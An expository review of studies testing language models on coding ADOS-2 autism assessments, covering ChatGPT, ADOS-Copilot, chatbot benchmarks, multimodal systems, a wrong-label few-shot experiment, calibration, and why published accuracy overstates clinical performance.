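*Exploiting ChatGPT for Diagnosing Autism-Associated Language Disorders and Identifying Distinct Features* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes 33 participants and 42 recordings and recommends that clinics adopt tools like ChatGPT. The 2025 version makes a weaker claim, that the system could supplement clinical judgement. One passage in it still gives the earlier count of 42 recordings, so it is unclear whether every result comes from the larger sample.

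### Odd phrases that nobody said

The model received only text, yet flagged monotone social phrases in 41% of picture descriptions and media quotations in 39%. The wording may have been enough to identify some quotations, but both features depend partly on intonation.

These guesses matter because of the rule Hu and colleagues used to turn the ten features into an A4 result. A media quotation or an echo alone was enough to put A4 above 0, so one mistaken quotation could decide the result. Without either, A4 was above 0 only if more than two of the remaining features were present.

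The paper includes a conversation in which this may have happened. The examiner asks whether the person goes to the movies with friends, and the transcript gives the reply as "We use gas movies." The model classified "gas movies" as a quotation from the media. But the examiner then said, "Oh, you talk about it?", so the person probably said something like "We just discuss movies."

Other phrases in the same conversation, such as "zillion blocks matching", could also be transcription errors. The examiner's lines contain similar nonsense. In another interview, the examiner appears to ask what the person has done so that others "wouldn't teach soon", which was probably "wouldn't tease you". The examiner presumably spoke normally, so the recognizer must have garbled at least some of the speech. Without the recordings, nobody can tell how many of the odd phrases the patient actually said.

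Hu and colleagues confirm one such error. A patient with an A4 code of 0 mentioned a friend called Carrie and, when asked, spelled the name. Google's software transcribed "there's Carrie" as "the miscarriage" and attributed the line to the examiner. In the transcript, the patient then seemed to respond to a miscarriage by reciting letters, and the model marked this as unconventional content.

### ADOS-Copilot and the six copied codes

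Jiang and colleagues tested ADOS-Copilot on complete Module 3 sessions that they had recorded in a clinic with 28 Chinese children, most of primary-school age. Sixteen of the children were on the autism spectrum and 12 were typically developing. Language models coded eight of the 14 items in the ADOS-2 total. The researchers took the other six codes from the clinician, added up all 14 and applied the usual cutoffs of 7 for autism spectrum and 9 for autism.

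The best accuracy at deciding whether a child was on the spectrum was 82%. When the researchers replaced the model's eight codes with random ones, accuracy was still 59%.

The cutoff explains most of this. If 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, eight random codes add up to 8 points on average, which is above the cutoff of 7. Even a child with no points on the six copied items would reach the cutoff 74% of the time, and a child with two copied points would reach it 94% of the time. Random scoring therefore places nearly everyone on the spectrum. Since 16 of the 28 children belonged there, a program that always answered "autism spectrum" would be right for 57% of the 28.

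The system classified 23 of the 28 children correctly (82%), seven more than the always-yes program, so the model's codes evidently contained some useful information. But with so few children, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 92%. Jiang and colleagues also compared 16 language models on these same children and reported the best result, which tends to overstate accuracy on new children.

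The six copied codes also helped the system, because they added the same points to its total as to the clinician's, so the two totals could differ only on the other eight items. A useful comparison would give every child the same number of points for those eight items, so that the classification depended only on the copied codes. This method might do quite well, because children's nonverbal and conversational scores tend to be correlated.

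The errors on single items are a better guide to what the models could do. The random results are also useful here, because they can be used to calculate how many children had a 1. A random code is wrong by one point on average if the clinician gave a 0 or a 2, but by only two-thirds of a point if the clinician gave a 1. For conversation, the random error of 0.857 means that 12 of the 28 children had a 1. A program that gave every child a 1 would be wrong by one point for the other 16, an average error of 16/28, or 0.57.

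The table shows the same calculation for every item. ADOS-Copilot combined the language model with a set of rules based on counts, such as how often the speakers took turns, and gave more weight to whichever had the smaller error. The averages are again calculated from the single-item errors, and they are higher than the paper's own averages of 0.48 and 0.46.

| Item | Every child given a 1 | Best language model | Model and rules combined |
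|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped language (A4) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Reporting of events (A7) | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Conversation (A8) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Shared enjoyment (B4) | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Social overtures (B7) | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Social response (B9) | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Reciprocal communication (B10) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rapport (B11) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| **Average of all eight** | **0.58** | **0.52** | **0.50** |
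| **Average without B4** | **0.53** | **0.57** | **0.55** |

The language model was more accurate on only three items than giving every child a 1. Its largest advantage was on shared enjoyment, where only one child had a 1. Most of the others probably had a 0, and the hospital statistics in the prompt would have indicated that the average was low. If shared enjoyment is excluded, giving every child a 1 produces a smaller average error than either version of ADOS-Copilot.

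The comparison with a constant answer undercuts the claim that the system was "competitive" with clinicians. A constant answer is useless in a clinic, however, because it cannot tell one child from another, and a model with a larger error may still rank children in a sensible order. Adding the rules to the model left the number of correct two-way classifications at 23. When the system also had to separate autism from autism spectrum, adding the rules raised the number from 20 to 21.

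Jiang and colleagues suggest that models do best on items with clearly described codes and little nonverbal content. Their example is reporting of events, which had the lowest average error across all the models they tested, at 0.56. But 19 of the 28 children had a 1 for that item, so a model that always guessed 1 would usually be right. Their explanation for the weaker results on A4 (stereotyped speech) is more convincing. They say a clinician may code it from one brief moment and the way a phrase sounded, neither of which stands out in a long transcript. In the BOSCC study, Prescott and colleagues also got worse results for stereotyped speech than for verbal exchanges.

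The transcripts may have misled the models too. Jiang and colleagues found the transcripts clearest when GPT corrected the speech recognizer's output and added speaker labels. In their example, a boy asks why there is a poison symbol on a bag, and the doctor explains that it is a recycling symbol. GPT's version reads smoothly but attributes the explanation to the boy, so he appears to answer his own question.

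### Chatbots and public transcripts

Most of the ADOS-2 recordings in these studies are private, so other teams cannot easily check the results. In October 2025, Lin, Rasool and colleagues tested chatbots on a public collection, ASDBank, in *Aiding Large Language Models Using Clinical Scoresheets for Neurobehavioral Diagnostic Classification*. They combined all the English transcripts from each person, which gave them 34 autistic and 44 non-autistic speakers. The chatbots had to identify autism rather than score ADOS-2 items.

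The researchers tried two methods. In direct diagnosis, the chatbot read the transcripts and labelled each speaker. In code generation, it wrote a labelling program, which the researchers ran on their own computer. They tried each method with and without the Autism Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire about preferences and habits.

The table gives accuracy. A program that always answered "autistic" would score 43.6%, and one that always answered "not autistic" would score 56.4%.

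| Chatbot | Direct, no questionnaire | Direct, with questionnaire | Code, no questionnaire | Code, with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 42.7% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| o3 | 60.3% | 43.6% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3.5 | – | – | 68% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | – | 74% | – |

When the models diagnosed people directly, only o3 without the questionnaire beat both calling everyone autistic and calling no one autistic, and it correctly diagnosed about three more people than the better of the two. With the questionnaire, o3's accuracy, F1 score and specificity of zero are all what it would get by calling everyone autistic. Its reported sensitivity of 43.6% must therefore be a mistake, because calling everyone autistic gives a sensitivity of 100%.

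The questionnaire was poorly suited to this task because its items cover things a short transcript may not mention, such as whether someone prefers to do things the same way over and over again. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that many items could not be rated reliably. In every round with the questionnaire, GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced suspiciously regular ratings, such as 3, 2, 1, 0 repeated from one item to the next. The researchers had also given the chatbots all the transcripts in one file, and suggest that presenting one person at a time might work better. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a model performs when it is given one transcript and criteria written for spoken behaviour, as in ADOS-Copilot.

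The chatbots did better when they wrote code to classify speakers than when they judged the speech themselves. They usually wrote a conventional program that counted words, gave more weight to distinctive ones and applied logistic regression. The researchers kept asking for improvements until two rounds brought none, and they measured each round on the same 78 people, so the accuracies are probably too high. For most of the chatbots, the non-autistic speakers whom these programs wrongly flagged had used filler words or fragmented sentences.

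Lin and colleagues conclude that chatbots perform worse than specialized classifiers. For autism, their benchmark was a classifier by Chu and colleagues with an accuracy of 76%, an F1 score of 0.85, a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of only 20%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the people in Chu's sample were autistic. Always answering "autistic" would have given an accuracy of about 76% and an F1 score of about 0.86. The benchmark was therefore no better than a constant answer, so the study doesn't show whether specialized classifiers can do this task well.

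### Newer systems that watch as well as listen

Two systems from 2026 add video, which provides evidence that transcripts lack. Neither scores complete ADOS-2 sessions.

Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on 400 short home videos. Clinicians had rated each video on 30 behaviours, including language, imitation and play. The researchers tested the model on 99 other children, 49 of them autistic and 50 neurotypical. The model's average weighted kappa with clinicians rose from 0.40 before fine-tuning to 0.56 after, and agreement improved on 27 of the 28 behaviours the researchers could compare.

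This is much better evidence that a model can learn clinicians' scoring than a change of prompt provides. But the agreement of 0.56 is below 0.60, which the researchers cite as the usual threshold for substantial agreement, and it covers only behaviours that both the model and the clinician considered visible. Agreement on expressive language reached 0.78, but stereotyped language remained difficult. The videos lasted about a minute and a half, and the researchers reasonably suggest that odd phrases are too rare to appear in such short clips.

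When Honarmand and colleagues asked the trained model directly whether each child was autistic, it correctly classified 31 of the 49 autistic children and 40 of the 50 others. Passing the model's 30 ratings to a separate classifier was more accurate, at 76.8%. The same classifier did about as well with clinicians' ratings, though a test on 99 children could miss a moderate difference. The researchers conclude that the language model should be used to rate behaviours, and a program designed for classification should be used to classify the children.

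The test was easier than clinical work because it left out children with other conditions. The test videos also came from several sources. Autistic children appeared in 30 of the 49 videos from the main US study and 19 of the 50 from YouTube and Bangladesh. Labeling every child from the US study autistic and every other child non-autistic would be correct for 61 of the 99 children, so a classifier could gain some accuracy by recognizing a video's source from its style.

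Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe ASDchat in *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*. They trained and tested it on 1,035 people aged 3 to 18 at 27 sites in China, of whom 315 had other developmental disorders. Each person took part in a structured interaction of five to ten minutes. ASDchat separated autistic from typically developing children with an AUC of 0.953.

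ASDchat links its evidence to ADOS-2 items and to times in the video, so a clinician can watch the relevant moments. In one example, it lists a child's failure to respond to a greeting at 120 seconds as a sign of autism and the child's steady gaze at 300 seconds as a sign against. But Chen and colleagues used the ADOS-2 items only as categories for labelling behaviour and did not calculate ADOS-2 scores. The system measures features of dialogue such as the number of turns and the share of speaking time but does not analyse the words, so it could detect that a child rarely replies, but not that a child describes doors as "apertures". Adding sound and dialogue to the video improved the results only slightly.

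### The case for assisting clinicians

The developers mostly propose these systems as aids. Hu and colleagues argue that a list of unusual features could help a clinician notice subtle signs and plan therapy. Jiang and colleagues hope that written reasons will make scoring more objective and help families understand a result, but they warn that doctors who rely on such technology may misdiagnose more often. Honarmand and colleagues propose that a model rate home videos and send high-risk cases to a clinician for faster review, with all 30 ratings open to inspection.

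None of these three teams measured whether clinicians coded faster or more accurately with a model's help, but a model could plausibly help. An examiner coding A4 has to remember odd phrases from an hour of conversation while also thinking about 28 or more other items. A program could list possible examples with timestamps, and the examiner could play each one. Anyone who listened to "gas movies" would probably find the error within seconds.

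That arrangement works only if the list is short and fairly complete. If a model flags ordinary speech as often as GPT-3.5 did with automatic transcripts, the examiner will spend much of the time dismissing false alarms. Newer models have not solved this. In a November 2026 study of hour-long transcripts, Lin and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested the chatbots, found that a model gave 31 of 40 children a 1 for A4, although clinicians had given most of the 40 a 0. They also found that showing models examples scored by clinicians did not improve agreement. Missed phrases are harder to catch than false alarms because an examiner who reviews only the listed passages will not hear them again.

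## A controlled test of whether models share the clinician's scale

A model may correctly rank two children by how well they converse and still give both the wrong code, because its threshold between a 1 and a 2 differs from the clinicians'. Researchers often try to correct this with few-shot prompting, which puts scored examples in the prompt, assuming that the model will learn the clinicians' standard from them. In November 2026, Lin and colleagues tested that assumption by showing a model the same examples with the clinicians' codes and then with deliberately wrong ones. If the model learns its standard from the codes, wrong codes should lower its agreement with clinicians.

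### The sessions and the video pilots

The team had 50 recordings of Module 3 sessions in Chinese, each 28 to 84 minutes long. Two of the files were identical, but one was listed with an ADOS-2 total of 2 and the other with a total of 11. The researchers could not tell which total was right, so they dropped both files, leaving 48 children.

They began with video, but the camera was fixed high in a corner of the room, and software detected a face in only 1% of the frames it sampled. The video still carried some information within one child's session. The team's system flagged some segments as most atypical, and a model that could interpret video rated these 0.64 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 10, than random segments of the same child. With a smaller, unrelated model, the gap was 0.50. No clinician checked the flagged segments.

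Comparisons between children failed. Predictions of the ADOS-2 total from video were off by 4.96 to 5.63 points on average, which was worse than the 4.73-point error from predicting the average total for every child. The features the software learned could identify which recording a segment came from 79% to 85% of the time, so they probably reflected the room and the child's appearance more than behaviour. Three simple statistics from the transcripts did better, with an average error of 4.04 points.

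The researchers concluded that models could rank moments within a session but had no common scale for comparing different children. They designed the main study to test whether children already scored by clinicians could provide that scale.

The researchers used only transcripts for this study. A speech recognizer transcribed each session in 16-second windows, without speaker labels, producing about 8,400 Chinese characters per child. Qwen3.8-27B, running on the team's own servers, then coded the eight items the researchers had judged to depend mainly on speech, including stereotyped language (A4), conversation (A8) and social response (B9). The researchers used eight children's transcripts only to check the output format, and the results come from the other 40 children. They registered their hypotheses, measures and pass criteria before the model scored anyone, so they could not pick the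 most favorable comparison afterwards.

### How the model produced a code

In direct scoring, the model read the whole transcript and the item's criteria, then gave a code.

The other methods began with an extraction step, in which the model listed up to eight pieces of evidence about the child, each with a time and a short quotation, and added a summary of two or three sentences. The prompt forbade scores and evaluative words. For three items, the model read only the activities most likely to contain relevant evidence, a method the researchers call routing. For the conversation item, it read the conversation activity and the interviews about emotions, social difficulties, friendship and loneliness. For the other five items, it read every window.

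In few-shot scoring, the model also received evidence about three other children, along with the clinicians' codes for them on the item (a 0, a 1 and a 2), before coding the new child.

The anchored comparison used the same three children, called anchors, but hid their codes. The model only had to judge whether the new child showed fewer difficulties than each anchor, about the same or more. A fixed rule then turned the three judgements into a code:

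support for a code = the product of three numbers, one per anchor: 0.7 if the judgement fits the code, 0.15 if it does not

Suppose the model rates a boy as having more difficulty with conversation than the anchor coded 0, about as much as the anchor coded 1, and less than the anchor coded 2.

| Possible code | Judgements this code would predict | Judgements that fit | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
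| 0 | same, fewer, fewer | 1 | 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.016 |
| 1 | more, same, fewer | 3 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 |
| 2 | more, more, same | 1 | 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.016 |

The boy gets a 1. If two codes had equal support, the rule would choose the one nearer the median code for that item.

For the wrong-label versions, the researchers changed the anchors' codes from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0. The same judgements now place the boy above a "1", level with a "2" and below a "0". No code fits all three judgements, but a 2 fits two of them, so the boy gets a 2.

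### Agreement with correct and wrong labels

The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappa over the eight items, and how often the model gave exactly the clinician's code.

| Method | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring of the full transcript | 0.30 | 45% |
| Extracted evidence, no examples | 0.22 | 37% |
| Few-shot, correct labels | 0.25 | 38% |
| Few-shot, wrong labels | 0.23 | 40% |
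| Anchored comparison, correct labels | 0.22 | 45% |
| Anchored comparison, wrong labels | 0.15 | 43% |

Even the best of these modest results is half the median weighted kappa of about 0.60 that human examiners reached on Module 4 items in the 2000 study. Always giving each item its most common code would have matched the clinicians 53% of the time across all 48 children, though such constant answers have a kappa of zero. Summing the eight items helped, as it does for human examiners. The model's sums from direct scoring correlated with the clinicians' sums at 0.60.

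Kappa rose slightly, from 0.22 with no examples to 0.25 when the model saw examples with the clinicians' codes. It was also slightly higher with wrong codes than with no examples, so part of the gain did not depend on the codes being right. Without the wrong-code version, Lin and colleagues might have attributed the gain to the clinicians' codes. Kappa was about 0.01 higher with correct codes than with wrong ones before rounding, and the lower confidence bound on that difference was −0.08. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical, correct codes could still have a true benefit of up to about 0.10.

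Wrong labels lowered agreement more in the anchored comparison, by 0.07, but this drop could also be due to chance. The fixed rule applies the labels there regardless of the model's output, so wrong labels should lower agreement substantially if the model's judgements are good. But the judgements were poor, with only 46% of 960 comparisons between a child and an anchor correct. Scoring both children separately and comparing the scores was correct 45% of the time. Comparing the model's score for the new child with the anchor's real code was correct 53% of the time, so the model did better with written criteria than with another child's evidence.

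Routing did not help either. On the three items concerned, the anchored comparison reached a kappa of 0.17 with routed evidence and 0.22 with the same number of randomly chosen windows, a difference that may be due to chance.

Direct scoring's advantage came entirely from the five items that depend on the whole session, where its kappa was 0.37, compared with 0.21 for scoring from extracted evidence. Eight quotations and a summary are probably too little to judge rapport over an hour. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, but it is a good reason to test any elaborate system against a plain reading of the transcript.

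The anchored comparison outperformed one other method, a calibration rule that replaced each of the model's scores with the code clinicians most often gave to other children the model had scored the same. The rule often gave every child the same code. Its exact agreement was the highest of any method, at 49%, but its kappa was only 0.06, so outperforming it is weak evidence that the anchored comparison works well.

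### Reacting to examples without learning from them

The labels did affect the model's output. When the researchers replaced correct labels with wrong ones, 107 of the 318 few-shot codes they could compare changed: 45 from wrong to right, 38 from right to wrong, and 24 from one wrong code to another. A team that checked only whether the examples affected the output might have concluded that the model was learning the clinicians' standard.

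Some of those changes may be random, and the researchers did not measure how often the model changes its answer to the same prompt. In a later run, they removed this randomness by turning off the model's step-by-step reasoning and taking the most probable permitted code. They ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a larger model, the same way. A changed code can move to either of two others, so about half of the changes should follow the shifted labels by chance.

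| Model | Kappa, correct labels | Kappa, wrong labels | Codes that changed | Changes that followed the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning | 0.25 | 0.23 | 34% | 61% |
| Qwen without reasoning | 0.23 | 0.24 | 14% | 67% |
| DeepSeek without reasoning | 0.26 | 0.26 | 10% | 48% |

Qwen followed the labels more often than chance in both runs. DeepSeek reacted less and showed no tendency to follow them. Neither model agreed better with clinicians when the labels were correct.

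*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) had earlier reported a similar result on simpler tasks. Randomly labelling the examples in a prompt barely hurt models' performance on classification and multiple-choice questions. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format of a reply. An ADOS-2 prompt that contains the criteria and the permitted codes already supplies much of this without examples.

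The mix of labels among the examples in a prompt can also shift a model's scores. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small model accept or reject answers to questions about videos after seeing four judged examples. When three of the four examples were acceptances, the model accepted 86% of the answers on one benchmark, while human judges had accepted 56.5%. Its agreement with the humans did not improve. When the examples were balanced or mostly rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the human rate. Only one set of examples had mostly acceptances, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

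Lin's team avoided this problem by including one 0, one 1 and one 2 in each prompt, whether the labels were correct or wrong. The two versions therefore differed only in which child had which code, and a model would need to learn from that pairing.

### Too many 1s

In direct scoring, the model was wrong on 175 of 320 codes, scoring 112 too high and 63 too low. If every error were a single point, the net effect would be to add an average of 1.2 points to a child's total, which could move a child near a cutoff across it.

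For stereotyped language, clinicians gave 31 of the 40 children a 0, but the model gave 31 of the 40 a 1. At least 22 children therefore received a 0 from the clinician and a 1 from the model. For social response, the model gave 37 of the 40 children a 1, and its kappa was 0.08.

The model's explanations did not help find these errors. Its stated reason described a different code from the one it gave in only 2% of cases, so a clinician would usually find the code and reason consistent even when both were wrong. The researchers also asked the model to cite the lines behind each code, and many of those it attributed to the child came from stretches where the examiner did most of the talking. But this was about as common for wrong codes (46%) as for right ones (47%), so it does not explain the errors.

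*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that models also avoid the ends of the scale when marking essays. One automated judge nevertheless ranked essays about as well as a single human marker. Its scores had a correlation of 0.481 with the average of two human markers' scores, while the two markers' scores had a correlation of 0.483 with each other. This comparison slightly favours the machine, because an average of two markers' scores is more reliable than one marker's score.

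### Ranking children and scoring them

After the main results were in, Lin and colleagues looked for information that the final codes had lost. A language model assigns a probability to each possible code before it produces one. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate an expected score:

expected score = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2)

Here are two invented children.

| Child | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | Most probable code | Expected score |
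|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Boy | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.35 |

Both would get a 1, but the expected scores show that the model found more evidence of difficulty in the boy's transcript.

Expected scores matched the clinicians' ranking of the 40 real children better than the codes from direct scoring did, with an average correlation of 0.54 compared with 0.36. When clinicians had given one child a 0 and another a 2, the expected scores put the two in the right order 91% of the time. Even for social response, where the most probable code was a 1 for 95% of the children, the correlation was 0.57.

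Part of this gain may come from turning off the model's reasoning, which the original direct scoring had used. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that models tend to be more certain of one score after reasoning, which leaves less information in the probabilities of the other scores. It also reports that the probability-weighted average score outperforms the most probable score across several kinds of judging task.

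If a model ranks children well, moving the boundaries between codes can improve the codes it gives. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for language models in general that does this without clinicians' codes. In simplified form, the method compares a child's probability of each code with the group average. If the group averages for codes 0, 1 and 2 are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, the girl's probability of a 0 is twice the average and her probability of a 1 is below average, so her code becomes a 0. The boy's probability of a 2 is twice the average, so his code becomes a 2.

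Batch calibration raised the kappa from 0.30 to 0.46. Setting each item's boundaries from the clinicians' codes for the other 47 children gave a slightly higher kappa of 0.50. The same kind of information had made no measurable difference as examples in the prompt, but it was apparently useful for adjusting the model's output.

These results need confirmation on new children, because the researchers devised the analysis after studying the same 40. The analysis also worked clearly for only one model. DeepSeek's expected scores again ranked children better than its most probable codes did, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.38, but its kappa after calibration was only 0.38, not significantly better than with direct scoring.

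Batch calibration would also be a problem in a clinic because a child's code would depend on who else was in the group. The same transcript might get a 2 if it stood out among mostly fluent, sociable children, but a 1 in a group with more marked difficulties. Human examiners apply the ADOS-2 criteria to one child at a time.

Research on depression shows how much these boundaries can matter. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Baihan Lin, 2026) compared 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule on 189 interviews. In a typical set-up, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were almost equally good at ranking people who met the cutoff on a depression questionnaire above those who didn't, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But with the usual cutoff applied to their scores, Qwen would flag 24 of every 100 people and Mistral would flag 80, compared with the 30 who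 met it on the questionnaire.

Resetting the cutoffs using questionnaire results from 40 people raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement between set-ups, though they still disagreed about one person in five. Moving a cutoff changes how many people a program flags but not the order in which it ranks them. Resetting the cutoffs of an ADOS-2 program could likewise stop it from giving nearly everyone a 1, but a child it had ranked wrongly would probably still get the wrong code.

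### What makes an hour-long session hard

The model's errors may come from the sessions as much as from its scoring standard. Lin and colleagues wrote 96 short fictional scenes with help from a language model, each designed to score 0, 1 or 2 on one item. On scenes where the evidence clearly pointed to one code, Qwen reached a kappa of 0.90 and did not favour the middle code, so it could apply the criteria in those cases.

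The researchers then made the scenes harder in controlled steps. They added episodes of behaviour that deserved a different code, removed relevant episodes, surrounded the scene with up to an hour of routine talk, garbled some characters or mixed in more of the examiner's speech. For each change, they made a control version with the same amount of added text but without the difficulty.

Mixed evidence lowered the correlation between expected scores and the intended codes the most, by 0.36 for Qwen and 0.34 for DeepSeek. Having fewer relevant episodes lowered it by 0.07 and 0.13, respectively. Spreading the evidence through a long transcript clearly lowered it only for DeepSeek. Garbled characters and extra examiner speech had no clear effect.

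Both models gave a minority of contrary episodes more weight than their share. On items where frequency matters, one atypical episode in four moved the expected score 42% to 45% of the way towards the score for consistently atypical behaviour. A clinician might sometimes do the same, since an occasional odd phrase can be enough for a 1 on stereotyped language. The researchers defined the correct code by what most episodes showed, so some apparent errors may be reasonable scoring. For reporting of events, where one good story earns credit, the models' scores correctly stayed close to the score for the best example.

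Scoring each episode separately and combining the results helped when the evidence was heavily mixed. The kappa was 0.59, compared with 0.27 to 0.32 for calibrated scoring of the whole transcript. With all the difficulties combined, however, it was only 0.31, compared with 0.48 to 0.52 for whole-transcript scoring. On average, only 1.4 of the 19 episodes in such a session contained any of the original scene, and even those were mostly routine talk. When the researchers used only the relevant episodes, which they could identify because they had built the sessions, the kappa was still only 0.43.

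### Limits of the study and stronger models

All 48 children came from one dataset, and each had only one set of clinician codes, so we can't tell how often two clinicians would have agreed on these sessions or how close the model came to that level of agreement. The recordings were also in two batches, with average ADOS-2 totals of 6.06 and 10.50. Direct scoring had a kappa of 0.22 in the first batch and 0.27 in the second, both below the combined 0.30, so some of the overall agreement may reflect the difference between the batches.

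The transcripts had no speaker labels. Such labels helped models in the BOSCC study by Prescott and colleagues, so they might have raised agreement here too. The test of examples was also narrow, with one child per code, chosen by a fixed rule and presented as extracted evidence. More examples, or complete transcripts, might give a model more to learn from.

Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is mid-sized by current standards. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion but uses only a small part of them for each piece of text, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Because of hardware limits, the team could run it only with reasoning switched off. Its results extend the finding to another model but do not show how a leading model would do with reasoning on.

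Stronger models may learn more from examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested models on examples with reversed labels and found that larger models were more likely to adopt the reversal, while small ones kept to the labels' usual meaning. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models given reversed labels for film reviews followed them about half the time, no more often than by guessing. A model that can adopt an unfamiliar rule from examples might also adopt a clinician's, and its agreement with the clinician should then fall when the example labels are wrong. The labels had little effect on DeepSeek, which does not fit this pattern, though the lack of reasoning may have limited the effect.

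No published study appears to have repeated the wrong-label test on ADOS-2 sessions with a leading model. The nearest evidence comes from a dementia screening task in which people draw a clock and an examiner scores the drawing from 0 to 5. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on 597 drawings. All four models underused the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings whose correct score was 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1. The newer GPT-5.4 had a larger average error than GPT-5.

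Thirty scored examples reduced GPT-5's average error from 0.67 to 0.56 points. The share of perfect drawings it scored as perfect rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of the worst drawings it scored correctly rose only from 35% to 41%. Larger sets of examples may help more. Zhang's team did not test examples with wrong scores, so the improvement may have come partly from seeing more drawings rather than from their scores.

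Experts can also convey a standard by explaining in writing how they handle difficult cases. In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) had five models rate depression and anxiety in 204 clinical interviews. The researchers work for a company that develops such systems. Claude Sonnet's depression scores correlated with the experts' at 0.85 but differed from them by an average of 3.6 points. Adding the experts' scoring conventions to the prompt improved the correlation for all five models, but it reduced the average error for only two and increased it for Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek R1.

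According to the abstract, absolute agreement reached 0.877 with these conventions. The results table instead lists 0.877 as DeepSeek R1's correlation, and lists the model's absolute agreement as 0.774 both with and without the conventions. The conventions helped the model rank patients but did not bring its scores closer to the experts'.

Training, which changes the model itself, has stronger support than prompting in autism research. Honarmand and colleagues found that their trained model agreed with clinicians better than the untrained one did. They suggest that training moved the model away from its general assumptions about how children behave and towards the clinicians' scoring conventions. Lin's team judged its 48 sessions too few for training.

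## Why accuracy in a study does not carry over to a clinic

Training can bring a model's codes closer to those of the clinicians who supplied the data. A clinic also needs to know how often the model will be right about its own patients, who may have other conditions, speak another dialect or sit in a noisier room. Published accuracy is often a poor guide to this because of faults in how researchers choose participants, divide their data and report results.

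### Clear cases on both sides

Many studies compare children already diagnosed with autism to children with no developmental concerns. Few of these children fall near the diagnostic boundary, so telling the two groups apart is easier than a clinician's task.

In an invented example, a program gives autistic children an average score of 60 and typically developing children an average of 40. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so a cutoff of 50 gives a sensitivity and specificity of 84%. A clinic then uses the same program and cutoff, but its non-autistic patients have ADHD or a language disorder and average 50, so specificity falls to 50%. If the clinic's autistic patients have subtler signs and average 55, sensitivity falls to 69%.

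A study can also exclude difficult cases after testing them. *Machine Learning Models for Early Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection* (Onyango, Wanjiku and Oketch, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Canvas Dx, an AI diagnostic system, had a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 81.6% "among determinate outputs". These figures leave out every child for whom the system gave no firm answer, and clinicians would probably want the most help with those children.

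### Small samples and repeated attempts

If a program flags 17 of 20 autistic children, its sensitivity is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 95%. If it flags 170 of 200, the interval narrows to between 79% and 89%.

A program that only guesses can score well on a small test by chance. If it labels 20 people at random, it has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right, an accuracy of 70%. If researchers try 12 unrelated versions on the same 20 people, there is about an even chance that at least one will reach 70%, and they may publish that one. Something similar happens whenever a team adjusts a program's settings, or picks the best of several models, using the same people on whom it reports accuracy. ADOS-Copilot's best result, for example, came from comparing 16 models on 28 children. Researchers can prevent this by setting some people aside and testing on them once,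 after every decision about the program is final.

*Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (2025) measured how sample size affects programs that detect depression from speech. Results varied too much when the test set had fewer than about 1,000 samples, and became stable once the training set had about 2,000. Almost all earlier depression studies had used a few hundred samples. The thresholds for autism may differ, but most of the studies described so far had fewer than 200 participants.

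### Shared voices and shared rooms

Suppose a researcher has 100 utterances from each of ten children, shuffles all 1,000, and uses 800 for training and 200 for testing. Each child will have about 80 utterances in the training set and 20 in the test set, so a program could learn to recognize the ten voices and the diagnosis that goes with each. It would then score close to 100% on the test set but be useless for assessing any other child.

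The solution is to keep all of one person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, as Kakouros and Myllylä did with their Finnish, French and Slovak speakers. But this does not remove clues about where the recordings were made. They recorded the Finnish autistic boys during a hospital-based social skills programme and the other Finnish boys at a school. A program could learn how recordings from the two buildings differ and use that to classify a new boy correctly.

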